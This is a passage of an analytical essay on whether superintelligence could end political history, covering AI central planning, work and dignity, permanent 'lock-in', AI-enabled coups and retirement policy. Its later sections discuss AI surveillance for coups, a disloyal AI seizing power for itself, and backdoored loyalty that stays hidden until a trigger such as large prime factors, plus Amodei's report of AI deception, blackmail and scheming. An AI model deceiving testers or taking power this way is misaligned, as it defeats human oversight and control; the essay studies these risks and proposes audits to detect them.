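In a chain of 100 cafés with *α* at 0.5, if headquarters can handle information from only 50 cafés, coordination has to make managers' efforts about three times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, about 1.5 times is enough. This applies only once headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, the managers should own the cafés in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, which is consistent with Hayek's view.

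Something like this has happened in American retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to take this trend much further, though they grant that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data.

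In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI could have the opposite effect. Headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as how to forecast demand or manage suppliers. If AI gave a café owner the same skills, she might not need to belong to a chain. He also doubts that a model of a company can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

He is right about that. A giant retailer can plan what goes on its shelves, but it buys its goods, buildings and labour at prices set by people outside the company. A planner running the whole world economy would have no outside prices to consult.

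A superintelligent planner could, however, calculate its own prices. To divide electricity between hospitals and steelworks, it would have to work out how much good another unit would do in each place, and that figure would serve as a price even if nobody paid it. So money could disappear, as Musk predicts, but the choices that prices now guide would remain.

Even a superintelligent planner might have trouble finding out what people want. If two families both tell the planner they want the same lakeside house more than anyone else does, neither loses anything by exaggerating. A price makes them give up something to support the claim, though it also favours the richer family. The planner could study the families' behaviour or scan their brains, but they might reasonably object. AI makes Hayek's objection to planning much weaker, but even perfect information would not settle whose wants should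 count for more.

### Work, dignity and the last man

Fukuyama gives a different reason why abundance would not satisfy people. He told Walker that people get their dignity from work, because a salary shows that they are useful to society. Money they receive just for existing doesn't show this, so he thinks a universal basic income will never be "a tenable idea". He also doubts that people would ever stop doing economically useful work, because their desires have no limit. Billionaires, for example, keep working even though they could stay in bed all day.

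The "last man" in the title of Fukuyama's 1992 book is Nietzsche's name for someone who has comfort and safety and no longer wants anything difficult. Fukuyama worried that people might become like this, and that they might rebel against it. He wrote that people who could not fight for a just cause, because it had already won, would fight against it out of boredom. His examples included the French students of 1968, who had grown up in one of the freest and richest societies in history, and the crowds that cheered the outbreak of war in 1914.

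These examples are weaker than they look. Historians have found that the cheering in 1914 came mostly from cities and that many villagers heard the news of war with dread. The students of 1968 also had real complaints, such as overcrowded universities and the war in Vietnam. Still, a small number of bored and ambitious people can start a conflict.

Kojève's account of Japan suggests that ambition can find a harmless outlet. During more than two centuries of almost unbroken internal peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, the samurai had no wars to fight and lived mainly on hereditary rice stipends. According to Walker, Kojève regarded the formal pursuits of the upper class as "pure snobbery".

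Walker doubts that such a life would suit people whom machines had made redundant. He suggests that aristocrats could enjoy flower arranging because they were masters and already had everyone's recognition. The objection is fair, but commoners took up these arts too. Many schools of tea ceremony and flower arranging awarded graded certificates, so a merchant who could never become a samurai could still rise in rank as a student of tea.

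The end of the Tokugawa period is less encouraging. Samurai of fairly low rank, many frustrated that birth kept them out of high office, led the movement that overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government abolished samurai stipends in 1876, and thousands of samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year. Formal pursuits had long absorbed much of the samurai's ambition, but not all of it, and they did not make up for lost rank and income.

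Other evidence comes from people who live without paid work. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had lost their job when the textile mill closed. The villagers had much more free time but borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. This fits Fukuyama's view. But the villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing income.

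The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed people in Germany as they reached retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, and they still had no work, but they became noticeably more satisfied once they could call themselves retired. This suggests that unemployment hurts partly because people feel they are failing to do what others expect. If nobody expected people to work, being without a job might hurt much less.

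Communities can also honour something other than paid work. In Israel, roughly half of ultra-Orthodox men have no paid job, and many of them study religious texts full time. Their neighbours respect them for it, so Fukuyama exaggerates when he calls the need for dignity through work nearly universal. But this respect has not prevented a political fight with other Israelis, many of whom resent paying for this way of life and excusing these men from military service, and the dispute has brought down governments.

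Whether people feel ashamed to take a payment may also depend on the reason for it. Alaska has sent nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and few seem ashamed to take it, because they regard it as their share of something they own. Restrepo mentions the possibility of treating computing power as a public resource in the same way. But the Alaskan dividend is far too small to live on, so it is little evidence about life without work.

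Restrepo ends his paper with a worry close to Fukuyama's. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". People might still have jobs, but they could no longer think that society depended on their work. This would be a loss for people as a group. It might matter less to each person, since one accountant quitting today would barely affect the economy. She matters to her colleagues, friends and family, and she would still matter to her friends and family after AGI.

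Fukuyama thinks that video games already give people an outlet for ambition, though he also thinks they encourage people to bring fantasies without consequences into politics. The idea that games are an outlet is in some tension with his claim that dignity needs useful work. Games and hobbies could probably satisfy many people who want to excel at something, but they would do less for someone who wants to rule a country.

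### What would settle the question

Some of these disagreements are about facts that economists could measure as AI improves. If rents on the best sites kept rising as fast as incomes while manufactured goods became nearly free, Hirsch would be right about positional goods. If people spent a steady or growing share of their income on things made by other people, labour's share would not fall to zero as Restrepo predicts. A fair test of central planning would be whether an AI could allocate something like housing well enough that people rarely wanted to trade what it gave them.

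Evidence about recognition will be harder to get, because trials of basic income usually pay a few people for a few years while nearly everyone around them still works. A better test would be to give a whole town a generous income for a generation and see whether its people became unhappy, found new things to compete over or turned to extreme politics. Even that test would be imperfect, because they would know that people in other towns still had jobs.

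Technology could also change what people want. In Bostrom's solved world, people can alter their own desires, so someone who envied a neighbour's lakeside house could remove the envy. If people chose this freely and could reverse it, it would be similar to what Buddhists and Stoics have tried to do through practice. It could also make people happier without taking anything from anyone else.

It would be different if a government made the choice for them. Fukuyama told Walker that compliance would be an obvious target for genetic engineering, because every society wants people who follow rules and cause no trouble. He also mentioned Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which rulers breed a lower class to serve the others. People's contentment is evidence that their society is good only if the society did not manufacture the desires it satisfies. Otherwise, a society of such people might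 seem to be the best form of society by Fukuyama's own standard if everyone in it were content, and any society could pass that test by redesigning its members.

Redesigning people's desires could therefore stop history without achieving its goal. Even then, history could easily restart if some people kept their ambition, because they would have fewer rivals and could take power more easily. To end the rivalry for good, nearly everyone would have to give up the desire to rule, and someone would have to make sure that nobody regained it.

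## Whether one political order could be made permanent

Nobody has yet made a political order permanent. Hitler's Reich lasted twelve years of the thousand he promised. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end history has to explain why an order backed by advanced AI would last permanently.

### Why political orders have not lasted

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. Less than three years after Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a congress of the party Stalin had terrorised. Political orders also fall to rivals. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Even if nobody overthrows an order, the people who inherit its instructions reinterpret them. The US Supreme Court decided in 1896 that the Constitution's promise of equal protection allowed segregated railway carriages, and in 1954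 that the same promise forbade segregated schools.

Fukuyama opposes life extension because he thinks societies would never change if new generations did not replace old ones. Walker suggested that longer lives might still be better once more of their effects were weighed. Fukuyama granted that people gain skills and knowledge as they age, but he thought much of this becomes rigid, and he wondered how many of his own attitudes just reflect the period he was born in.

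The evidence is mixed on whether a regime would last much longer if its rulers did not age. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, presumably because coups, revolts and wars remove so many of them first.

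Fukuyama's own examples are also mixed. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died, but Cuba's one-party system survived Castro's death. A cure for ageing would therefore remove one cause of political change and leave several others. If Fukuyama is right that public opinion shifts as generations replace one another, a cure might do more to slow those shifts than to keep any particular dictator in office.

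### Storing, applying and defending a set of values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove the other causes as well. They count a feature of the future as locked in once its range of plausible outcomes has shrunk greatly. *What is lock-in?* attributes a narrower definition to Riedel, in which a singleton has values that never change. Under the broader definition, events in a locked-in world could still vary a lot. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but their argument does not require superintelligence.

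The argument that a political order could be made permanent begins with the possibility of storing minds as software. Many people still try to follow the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think of embryo research. A stored mind, whether a copy of a human brain or an AI that had studied the intentions of the order's founders, could answer questions the founders never considered.

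Computers can also store such a mind almost perfectly. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and a vote among nine has about a one in 80 million chance. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy nine copies in one building, so the institution would keep them far apart and replace any damaged ones.

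Even perfectly stored values still have to be applied to new cases. Suppose a constitution gives every adult a vote, and centuries later people learn to copy themselves. Someone has to decide whether each copy may vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the stored mind in its original state and asking it. To guard against a slanted briefing, several restarted copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions.

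AI officials doing everyday work would have to keep learning, which might change their values. The institution could often reset them to an earlier state, test them in simulated crises and have less experienced copies check their decisions. These measures work best against random changes. If a new argument persuaded every copy, a majority vote would confirm the change. A sufficiently cautious institution could ban the argument, or even halt all philosophy and technological research. That would make it very stable, but it might never discover that its founders had made a mistake.

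Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, but machines could survive on stored or nuclear energy. A general strike would achieve nothing if loyal AI systems did every essential job. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person.

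Their figures allow a rough estimate of what watching everyone would cost. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for $10 an hour. Using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people all year would have cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's output. Computing prices have fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that pace the cost would be about $3 trillion after thirty years. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

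### What is possible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues mostly claim that a permanent order is feasible. They allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution that its own founders could not later change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will affect the quality of civilisation for a meaningful fraction of its existence.

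| Conclusion | Kind of claim | How confident its proponents are |
|---|---|---|
| Values could survive in storage for millions of years | Feasibility | Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument solid |
| AI institutions could keep applying them faithfully | Feasibility | They think this more likely than not, but less certain |
| A dominant institution could prevent disruption | Feasibility | They consider this solid, unless it meets aliens or runs out of resources |
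| Events this century will have effects that last about as long as civilisation | Likelihood | MacAskill considers this fairly likely |

MacAskill argues that past change does not guarantee future change, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He is responding to the view that the effects of anything we do, short of causing human extinction, will eventually fade. He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

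A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison helps only if something similarly slows history. MacAskill suggests that immortal rulers, designed successors, an end to new inventions and the absence of rivals could do this. These mechanisms are plausible, but his estimate of a third is a judgement. Karnofsky also believes that this century could settle the distant future, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

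### How small the risk has to be

If an order has a constant chance *r* of falling each century, its chance of lasting *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having fallen, is about 0.69/*r* centuries when *r* is small.

| Chance of falling each century | Half-life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 years | Practically zero |
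| 0.01% | 690,000 years | 37% |
| 0.001% | 6.9 million years | 90% |

A 1% risk of collapse per century would be remarkably low by historical standards, but still far too high to make a political order permanent. The middle row matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, of the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation. An order no better protected from natural disasters than we are would probably not last a million years, even if nobody rebelled.

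The risk of collapse also has to stay small. An order with a 0.001% risk in every century but one, and a 50% risk in that one, has only about a 45% chance of lasting a million years. A single war or a botched replacement of its AI systems could raise the risk that much.

The risk might instead fall over time. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such periods would cover more than ten million years. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have a 12% chance of surviving all twenty. At 97% per period, its odds would be slightly better than even.

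A government could therefore start with far from perfect security, but each success would have to double the length of the next secure period. No past regime has managed this for long. The Soviet Communist Party had far more experience of holding power in 1985 than in 1925, yet it had lost power by the end of 1991.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably enter one eventually. If the chance of entering an order that nobody could end were 1% per century, society would probably enter one within about 6,900 years. Anyone who expects political change to continue forever therefore has to believe either that no such order is possible or that people can keep the chance of entering one extremely small.

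### Seizing power

To be permanent, a political order needs enough power to defend the values it has stored. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis predicts that one authority will eventually have that power, but someone would still have to acquire it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to do so.

Coups have usually needed many helpers, such as soldiers to occupy the capital and clerks to keep paying the soldiers. AI systems loyal to one person could replace most of these helpers. A president might openly have such systems built, or an engineer might secretly train systems to obey someone else.

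In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how someone might use AI to keep power. Armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI reading everyone's messages could list people who disagreed with the government, even if they had never openly criticised it. Chatbots that people had used for years could shape their opinions, and an AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan strategy. He especially fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

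Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. His ranking deserves some caution because he runs an American AI company that supplies his country's defence and intelligence agencies. But his account of how rulers could do without human helpers applies to any government.

Nuclear weapons might deter a country from using such tools to conquer the world. But Amodei suggests that the country might use AI to find and destroy nuclear submarines, or use surveillance and propaganda to defeat others without any clear moment for a nuclear response, though he does not claim that either would definitely work. Even if deterrence held, he thinks several autocratic blocs might each repress their own people indefinitely, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Political change could then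 stop even though no single power ruled the world.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster because AI turned extra output into extra workers. If *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant, its output after *t* years is

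*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose one country produces 60 units a year and the rest of the world produces 40, with output initially growing at 6% in the leading country and 4% elsewhere. Under the formula, the leader produces 600 units a year after 15 years and everyone else produces 100. After another 18 months, the leader produces 6,000 and everyone else about 118, so the leader's share of world output has risen from 60% to 98%. The leader's output becomes infinite soon afterwards, so the formula must break down by then.

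The leading country needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another as a larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought estimates that if its share grew as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

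The main difficulty is that other countries can copy inventions. American AI would be most valuable if companies could use it in factories around the world, so German workers might learn from it how to build robots in Germany. Those robots would be German, and each generation could build the next there. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would be much easier to protect once AI systems had replaced the human staff who leak them. That is a good point about secret software, but it does not apply to robots already in another country's factories.

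A winning alliance might also split. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to begin, unless they shared an ideology or could make a binding promise to stay together.

A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. If a country claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output, it could keep that share even after other countries caught up with its technology. But this wealth would not necessarily let it rule them. North Korea produces less than 0.1% of the world's output, and far richer countries have not managed to replace its government.

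### Agreeing to a common authority

States could also create a single order together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on work in progress, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a world government. If its AI improved itself quickly enough, the project could disarm other countries, prevent them from building their own superintelligence and claim the resources of space. The project itself would decide whether to give this power away.

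The note therefore favours a project run by several democratic governments over one run by a company or a single state. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger shares for larger countries. If every person had an equal vote, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens.

States could also remain separate and make a treaty that their AI systems enforced. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey the treaty, then inspect each other's systems. This would help prevent the broken promises that can lead rational rivals to war. But the countries would need to understand an AI's internal workings well enough to know what it would do in a crisis.

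### Vague instructions and disloyal machines

A critic could argue that nobody's values are precise enough to preserve. This objection casts more doubt on whether an order could stay faithful to its founder's values than on whether it could last. The stored mind that Finnveden and colleagues propose could always give some answer, so the order would not fail for lack of instructions. But suppose ten restarted copies of a founder split five to five on whether digital people may vote. The institution could toss a coin and enforce the result for a million years. The order would be permanent, but it would be misleading to say it had preserved the founder's view.

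The reliability of AI is a more serious problem. Amodei compares training an AI to growing something rather than building it, and says AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming. In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. The reader concludes that the attempt could make it easy for a disloyal AI to take power for itself.

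Tests might miss the disloyalty, because an AI could behave perfectly until it saw a signal its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues would supplement tests by examining the AI's internal workings directly. They also point out that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods, because no competitor would be pressuring it.

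However, the institution has to become dominant first, and while it is still competing, it may have to hand power to systems it has not had time to check. Finnveden and colleagues concede that failure would probably mean rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. Such an AI could end the human part of history, but it would bring history to a standstill only if it could keep its own values fixed.

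Loyal officials could still form factions if each also wanted power for itself. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and giving every post in the Politburo, the army and the police to a copy. He thinks the regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsiders had interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that copies of one person could come into conflict, because many human goals are about oneself. Each copy might want to be in charge, and would know exactly how dangerous the others were. AI officials would avoid this rivalry if their designers succeeded in making them care only about the political order.

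### An order spread across the stars

A capital could not govern the galaxy by issuing orders, because a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Finnveden and colleagues argue that colonies with the same stable values would not need orders. If their methods diverged, the colonies could settle the differences using rules they had agreed on before they separated.

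But spreading out makes the founding values harder to destroy and unanimity harder to maintain. Suppose a thousand colonies each have a 0.001% chance per century of abandoning those values. It is extremely unlikely that all of them will do so soon, but the chance that at least one will in a given century is about 1%, so the colonies would probably stop being unanimous within about 7,000 years.

The outcome depends on whether star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they are much easier to defend, the loyal colonies and the dissident one could not conquer each other. MacAskill thinks such an advantage could make the first division of space extremely important. If governments let settlers keep whatever they reached first, whoever was most powerful at the time could keep most of the resources. An auction would favour whoever was richest. The race to claim star systems could begin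 soon after an intelligence explosion because, by MacAskill's estimate, a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output could send small probes to every star system in the galaxy.

Past advantages for defenders have been temporary. Castles, for example, became easier to capture as cannon improved. An advantage that remained at technological maturity might last, because there would be no better weapons left to invent. Borders between star systems could then become permanent without a central ruler, although each system might still change its own government many times.

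### Making the rules for change permanent

A lasting order could also protect people's ability to change it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as voting and moral reflection. Germany's 1949 constitution works a little like this. Two-thirds of each chamber of parliament can amend most of it, but no majority may abolish the principles of human dignity and democracy.

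Such an order would still allow change if its voters could switch between markets and planning. Some permanent restrictions might even be necessary to keep change possible, because without them one generation could vote to end elections forever.

Free institutions might not keep a society open to change if people could design their successors. MacAskill points out that rulers would not need to watch citizens who had been designed to love them. Those citizens could have free elections and never vote for change. People might also make their own beliefs permanent under social pressure, for example by ensuring that they would always be hostile to any view their neighbours considered wicked. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people whose values nobody has decided in advance. Protecting openness could therefore mean limiting what parents and governments may choose for the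 next generation.

Another option is to make the first arrangement temporary. Forethought proposes a binding agreement to renegotiate how an AGI project is governed after a set number of years, because its members would understand the problem better by then. It mentions Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent. Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States a majority of the votes, and the agreement that replaced it in 1973 took that majority away.

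This is encouraging, but the other members could have stopped cooperating or built their own satellites. Members of an AGI project might have neither option if one of them controlled the AI. They would have to share control from the beginning, perhaps by designing the AI so that it carried out major orders only if several governments approved them.

Even people with good intentions might resist giving up control. MacAskill observes that leaving the future open can look reckless to someone who fears that fascists will one day take over. A fascist could have the same fear about democrats, so each would want to make their own political order permanent before the other could.

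### Evidence for and against permanence

A long record of stability would not prove that an order was permanent. An order with a 1% risk of falling each century has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, so lasting that long would hardly distinguish it from an order with a 0.001% risk. Testing the mechanisms that are supposed to keep an order stable would provide better evidence.

Researchers could train a hidden loyalty into an AI and test whether auditors who hadn't been told about it could find it. If the auditors kept succeeding, even with AIs more capable than the auditors' own systems, permanent institutions would become more credible. Researchers could also give copies of one AI different jobs for several years, then see whether they still decided difficult cases the same way. If the copies kept drifting apart despite frequent resets, that would count heavily against permanence.

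Whether one political order could become permanent also depends on how power is distributed. If competitors keep matching the best AI systems within months, one country will find it harder to seize control or outgrow the rest. A widening lead would make both more likely, especially if autonomous weapons let a few people command an army without anyone else's consent. Reliable inspection of other countries' AI would help states maintain a balance of power, but it could also help them enforce a permanent treaty.

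Political behaviour would show whether people were likely to use these abilities. China's legislature removed presidential term limits in 2018, which fits MacAskill's expectation that people in power will try to keep it. If the leaders of a country far ahead in AI accepted foreign inspectors and gave up emergency powers on a date set in advance, that would be a good reason to think he is too pessimistic.

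## Whether today's political and economic concerns would lose their point

If one political order could last for millions of years, the arguments people have just before it begins could matter more than any others in history. Some people instead make the irrelevance claim, that superintelligence would make today's political and economic concerns pointless.

In January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners not to save for a retirement 10 or 20 years away because "It won't matter," according to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He predicted that AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that within five years even people without savings would get better medical care than is now available.

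The same reasoning could apply to any policy whose benefits come late:

1. The policy costs something now, and most of its benefits come after some future date.
2. Superintelligence will probably arrive before that date.
3. It will then either solve the problem or change the world so much that the policy makes no difference.
4. So the policy probably isn't worth its cost.

This is sometimes good reasoning. A city that built stables in 1905 to last fifty years wasted much of the money, because cars soon replaced horses. Many of today's policies also take decades to have their full effect. A 35-year-old worker will probably retire around 2060, and a government that borrows now may not have to repay for thirty years. Much of the benefit of cutting carbon emissions comes late in the century. A child who starts school in 2026 will look for a first full-time job in the 2040s.

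### What the argument requires about timing

Suppose a policy would produce benefits worth 100 in 2050, and there is a 60% chance that superintelligence will have made it pointless by then. Leaving aside the usual discount for delay, its expected benefits are worth 40, so the policy is still worth adopting if it costs 30.

The 60% combines two estimates, which could be an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it makes this policy pointless if it does. Someone who accepted the same 75% but put the chance of arrival at only 30% would value the policy at about 78.

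Informed people disagree at least as much about timing. In a late-2026 newsletter, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI systems capable of all remote work, or of overthrowing governments, might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not. Arvind Narayanan expects the effects of AI to take decades. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk that AI would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, but that there was "enormous uncertainty at almost every level" about how.

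Uncertainty about when superintelligence might arrive reduces the value of distant benefits most. If superintelligence had about a 3.7% chance each year of making a policy pointless, the chance of this happening by 2050 would be 60%. A benefit worth 100 would have an expected value of 86 if it came in 2030, 68 in 2036 and 15 in 2076. This is a good reason to prefer policies that bring benefits soon, such as school lunches, which feed children the same day.

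Musk's advice requires much more confidence than 60%. Suppose a worker values each doubling of her spending equally, however rich she is, and would save 10% of her income for retirement if AI did not exist. If there is a 60% chance that her savings will be useless, she should still save a little over 4%. Saving nothing could leave her destitute if Musk is wrong, whereas saving needlessly would mean missing some holidays. Many people have no margin for the first mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

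These calculations also leave out a policy's effect on the transition itself. Suppose the policy with a payoff in 2050 has a 5% chance overall of also shaping a lasting settlement, and that doing so is worth 2,000. That adds 100 to the policy's value, raising it from 40 to 140, which is more than the 100 it would be worth if nobody expected superintelligence. Even a 3% chance would bring its value back to 100.

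The larger number is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a favourite policy might shape the far future. A policy could also make the settlement worse. If it had a 5% chance of improving the settlement by 2,000 and a 4% chance of damaging it by as much, it would be worth only 60. Raising the retirement age by a year is unlikely to affect the settlement either way, while giving every citizen shares in AI companies or deciding who commands an automated army is much more likely to affect it.

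### Pensions, debt, climate and schools

The claim that money won't matter after AGI can mean only that saving money to spend then is a bad strategy, not that money will disappear. One reader said he meant it this way in the discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* on the web forum LessWrong. Another asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Someone replied that the extra wealth might pay for a longer life.

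The economist Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is optimistic about AI but argues that it cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. A more specific problem is that nobody becomes comfortable just because the world is rich. A worker without savings would need a law, a gift or some other arrangement that gave her a share. Saving privately might then be pointless, but only because people had settled the politics of pensions in her favour.

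Public debt could still be a concern in a much larger economy, even though growth can make debt easier to repay. A country that owes a year's output would owe only a tenth of a year's output if its economy grew tenfold and the debt stayed the same. But governments usually repay old loans by taking out new ones, and interest rates would probably rise in a booming economy. If output grew by 20% a year and the government paid 25% interest, its debt would rise from 100% to about 150% of output in ten years, even if taxes covered all its other spending.

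Even with superintelligence, governments might not collect enough tax to fund a basic income. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that in rich countries taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. When AI replaces the worker, that money becomes profit, which governments tax much less. In his simulations, a state that promises everyone a basic income without enough tax revenue falls into debt that grows faster than its economy. Debt would therefore matter less only if governments found a way to tax the new wealth.

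Superintelligence might limit climate change by providing cheap clean energy and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Today's emissions would then do less harm in 2100 than people now expect. But carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet until something removes it, so heatwaves and floods would continue while people built the machines. An extinct species might never come back. The prospect of superintelligence is therefore a reason to give more weight to protecting people over the next twenty years, and somewhat less to reducing damage that would come much later.

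Schooling that prepares children for a particular job is more vulnerable, because machines might take over the job before the children are old enough to do it. But school also teaches children to read, argue and judge whether a claim is true. Mounk and Williams discussed whether young people are already losing some of these skills by letting AI think for them. If people are to supervise AI or vote on what it may do, these skills could become more important even as they stop affecting wages.

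### How today's wealth could become permanent

Some writers think present inequalities would matter more, because the transition would fix them in place. Rudolf Laine made this case in December 2024 in "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", which also appeared online under the name L Rudolf L as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

Laine observes that talent is now hard to buy. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, few people are, and the best of them may care more about their work than about pay. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. But anyone with enough computers could make copies of a brilliant AI researcher, and the copies would work on whatever their owner chose. Rich people could then buy results much more reliably, while people without money would lose their best chance of overtaking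 them.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe a related mechanism in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When workers are scarce, extra capital earns less, just as a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. It also raises wages, which limits inequality.

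This depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, in this case between machines and workers. In a standard model with capital *K* and labour *L*,

capital income / wages = *c* (*K*/*L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*),

where *c* is a constant. If *σ* is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker halves the ratio of capital income to wages. If *σ* is 2, doubling it raises the ratio by about 41%. An economy in which owners of capital began with a third of all income would then pay them about 94% after ten doublings. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates to show that substitution has been difficult, at least in America, but they expect AI and robots to make it easy.

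Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth earned the same return, and wages shrank to almost nothing, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans keep much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help build robots, while the Gini coefficient for shares in public companies is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

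Differences in saving would widen the gap. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and earn 20% a year on them, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other half. After 30 years the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. Today a child of the second family could catch up by starting a successful business, but AI systems might start nearly all new businesses, and those systems would have owners. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and then saved the most, or to their heirs.

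The same would apply to countries. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing machines for workers who had little equipment. They would lose this advantage if machines could run without workers. Laine adds that rich countries would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, so the world could come to resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

### Where the mechanism could fail

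The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this conclusion depends on an extreme case. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that labour's share of income can reach zero only if people no longer have a comparative advantage at any task or if capital grows without limit. Capital keeps growing only if the next machine always earns enough to cover its own loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn at least 33%, however many machines already exist. Otherwise, capital's share might stop at 70 or 80%.

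Albrecht is right that capital's rising share of income need not reach 100%, but society could still be extremely unequal if it reached 80%. Obsolescence is also a weaker barrier than his figures suggest, because an old chip loses value largely because the same money now buys a better one. People who kept replacing their chips could own more computing power every year even if its total value stayed the same.

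A more basic doubt is whether present property rights would survive. *On Owning Galaxies* blames a lack of imagination for the belief that people will exchange their shares in AI companies for galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume that the world will go on supporting human life. They do say they are exploring what follows if Piketty's model applies, so their argument is best understood as a warning about what happens if people keep control and present property rights survive.

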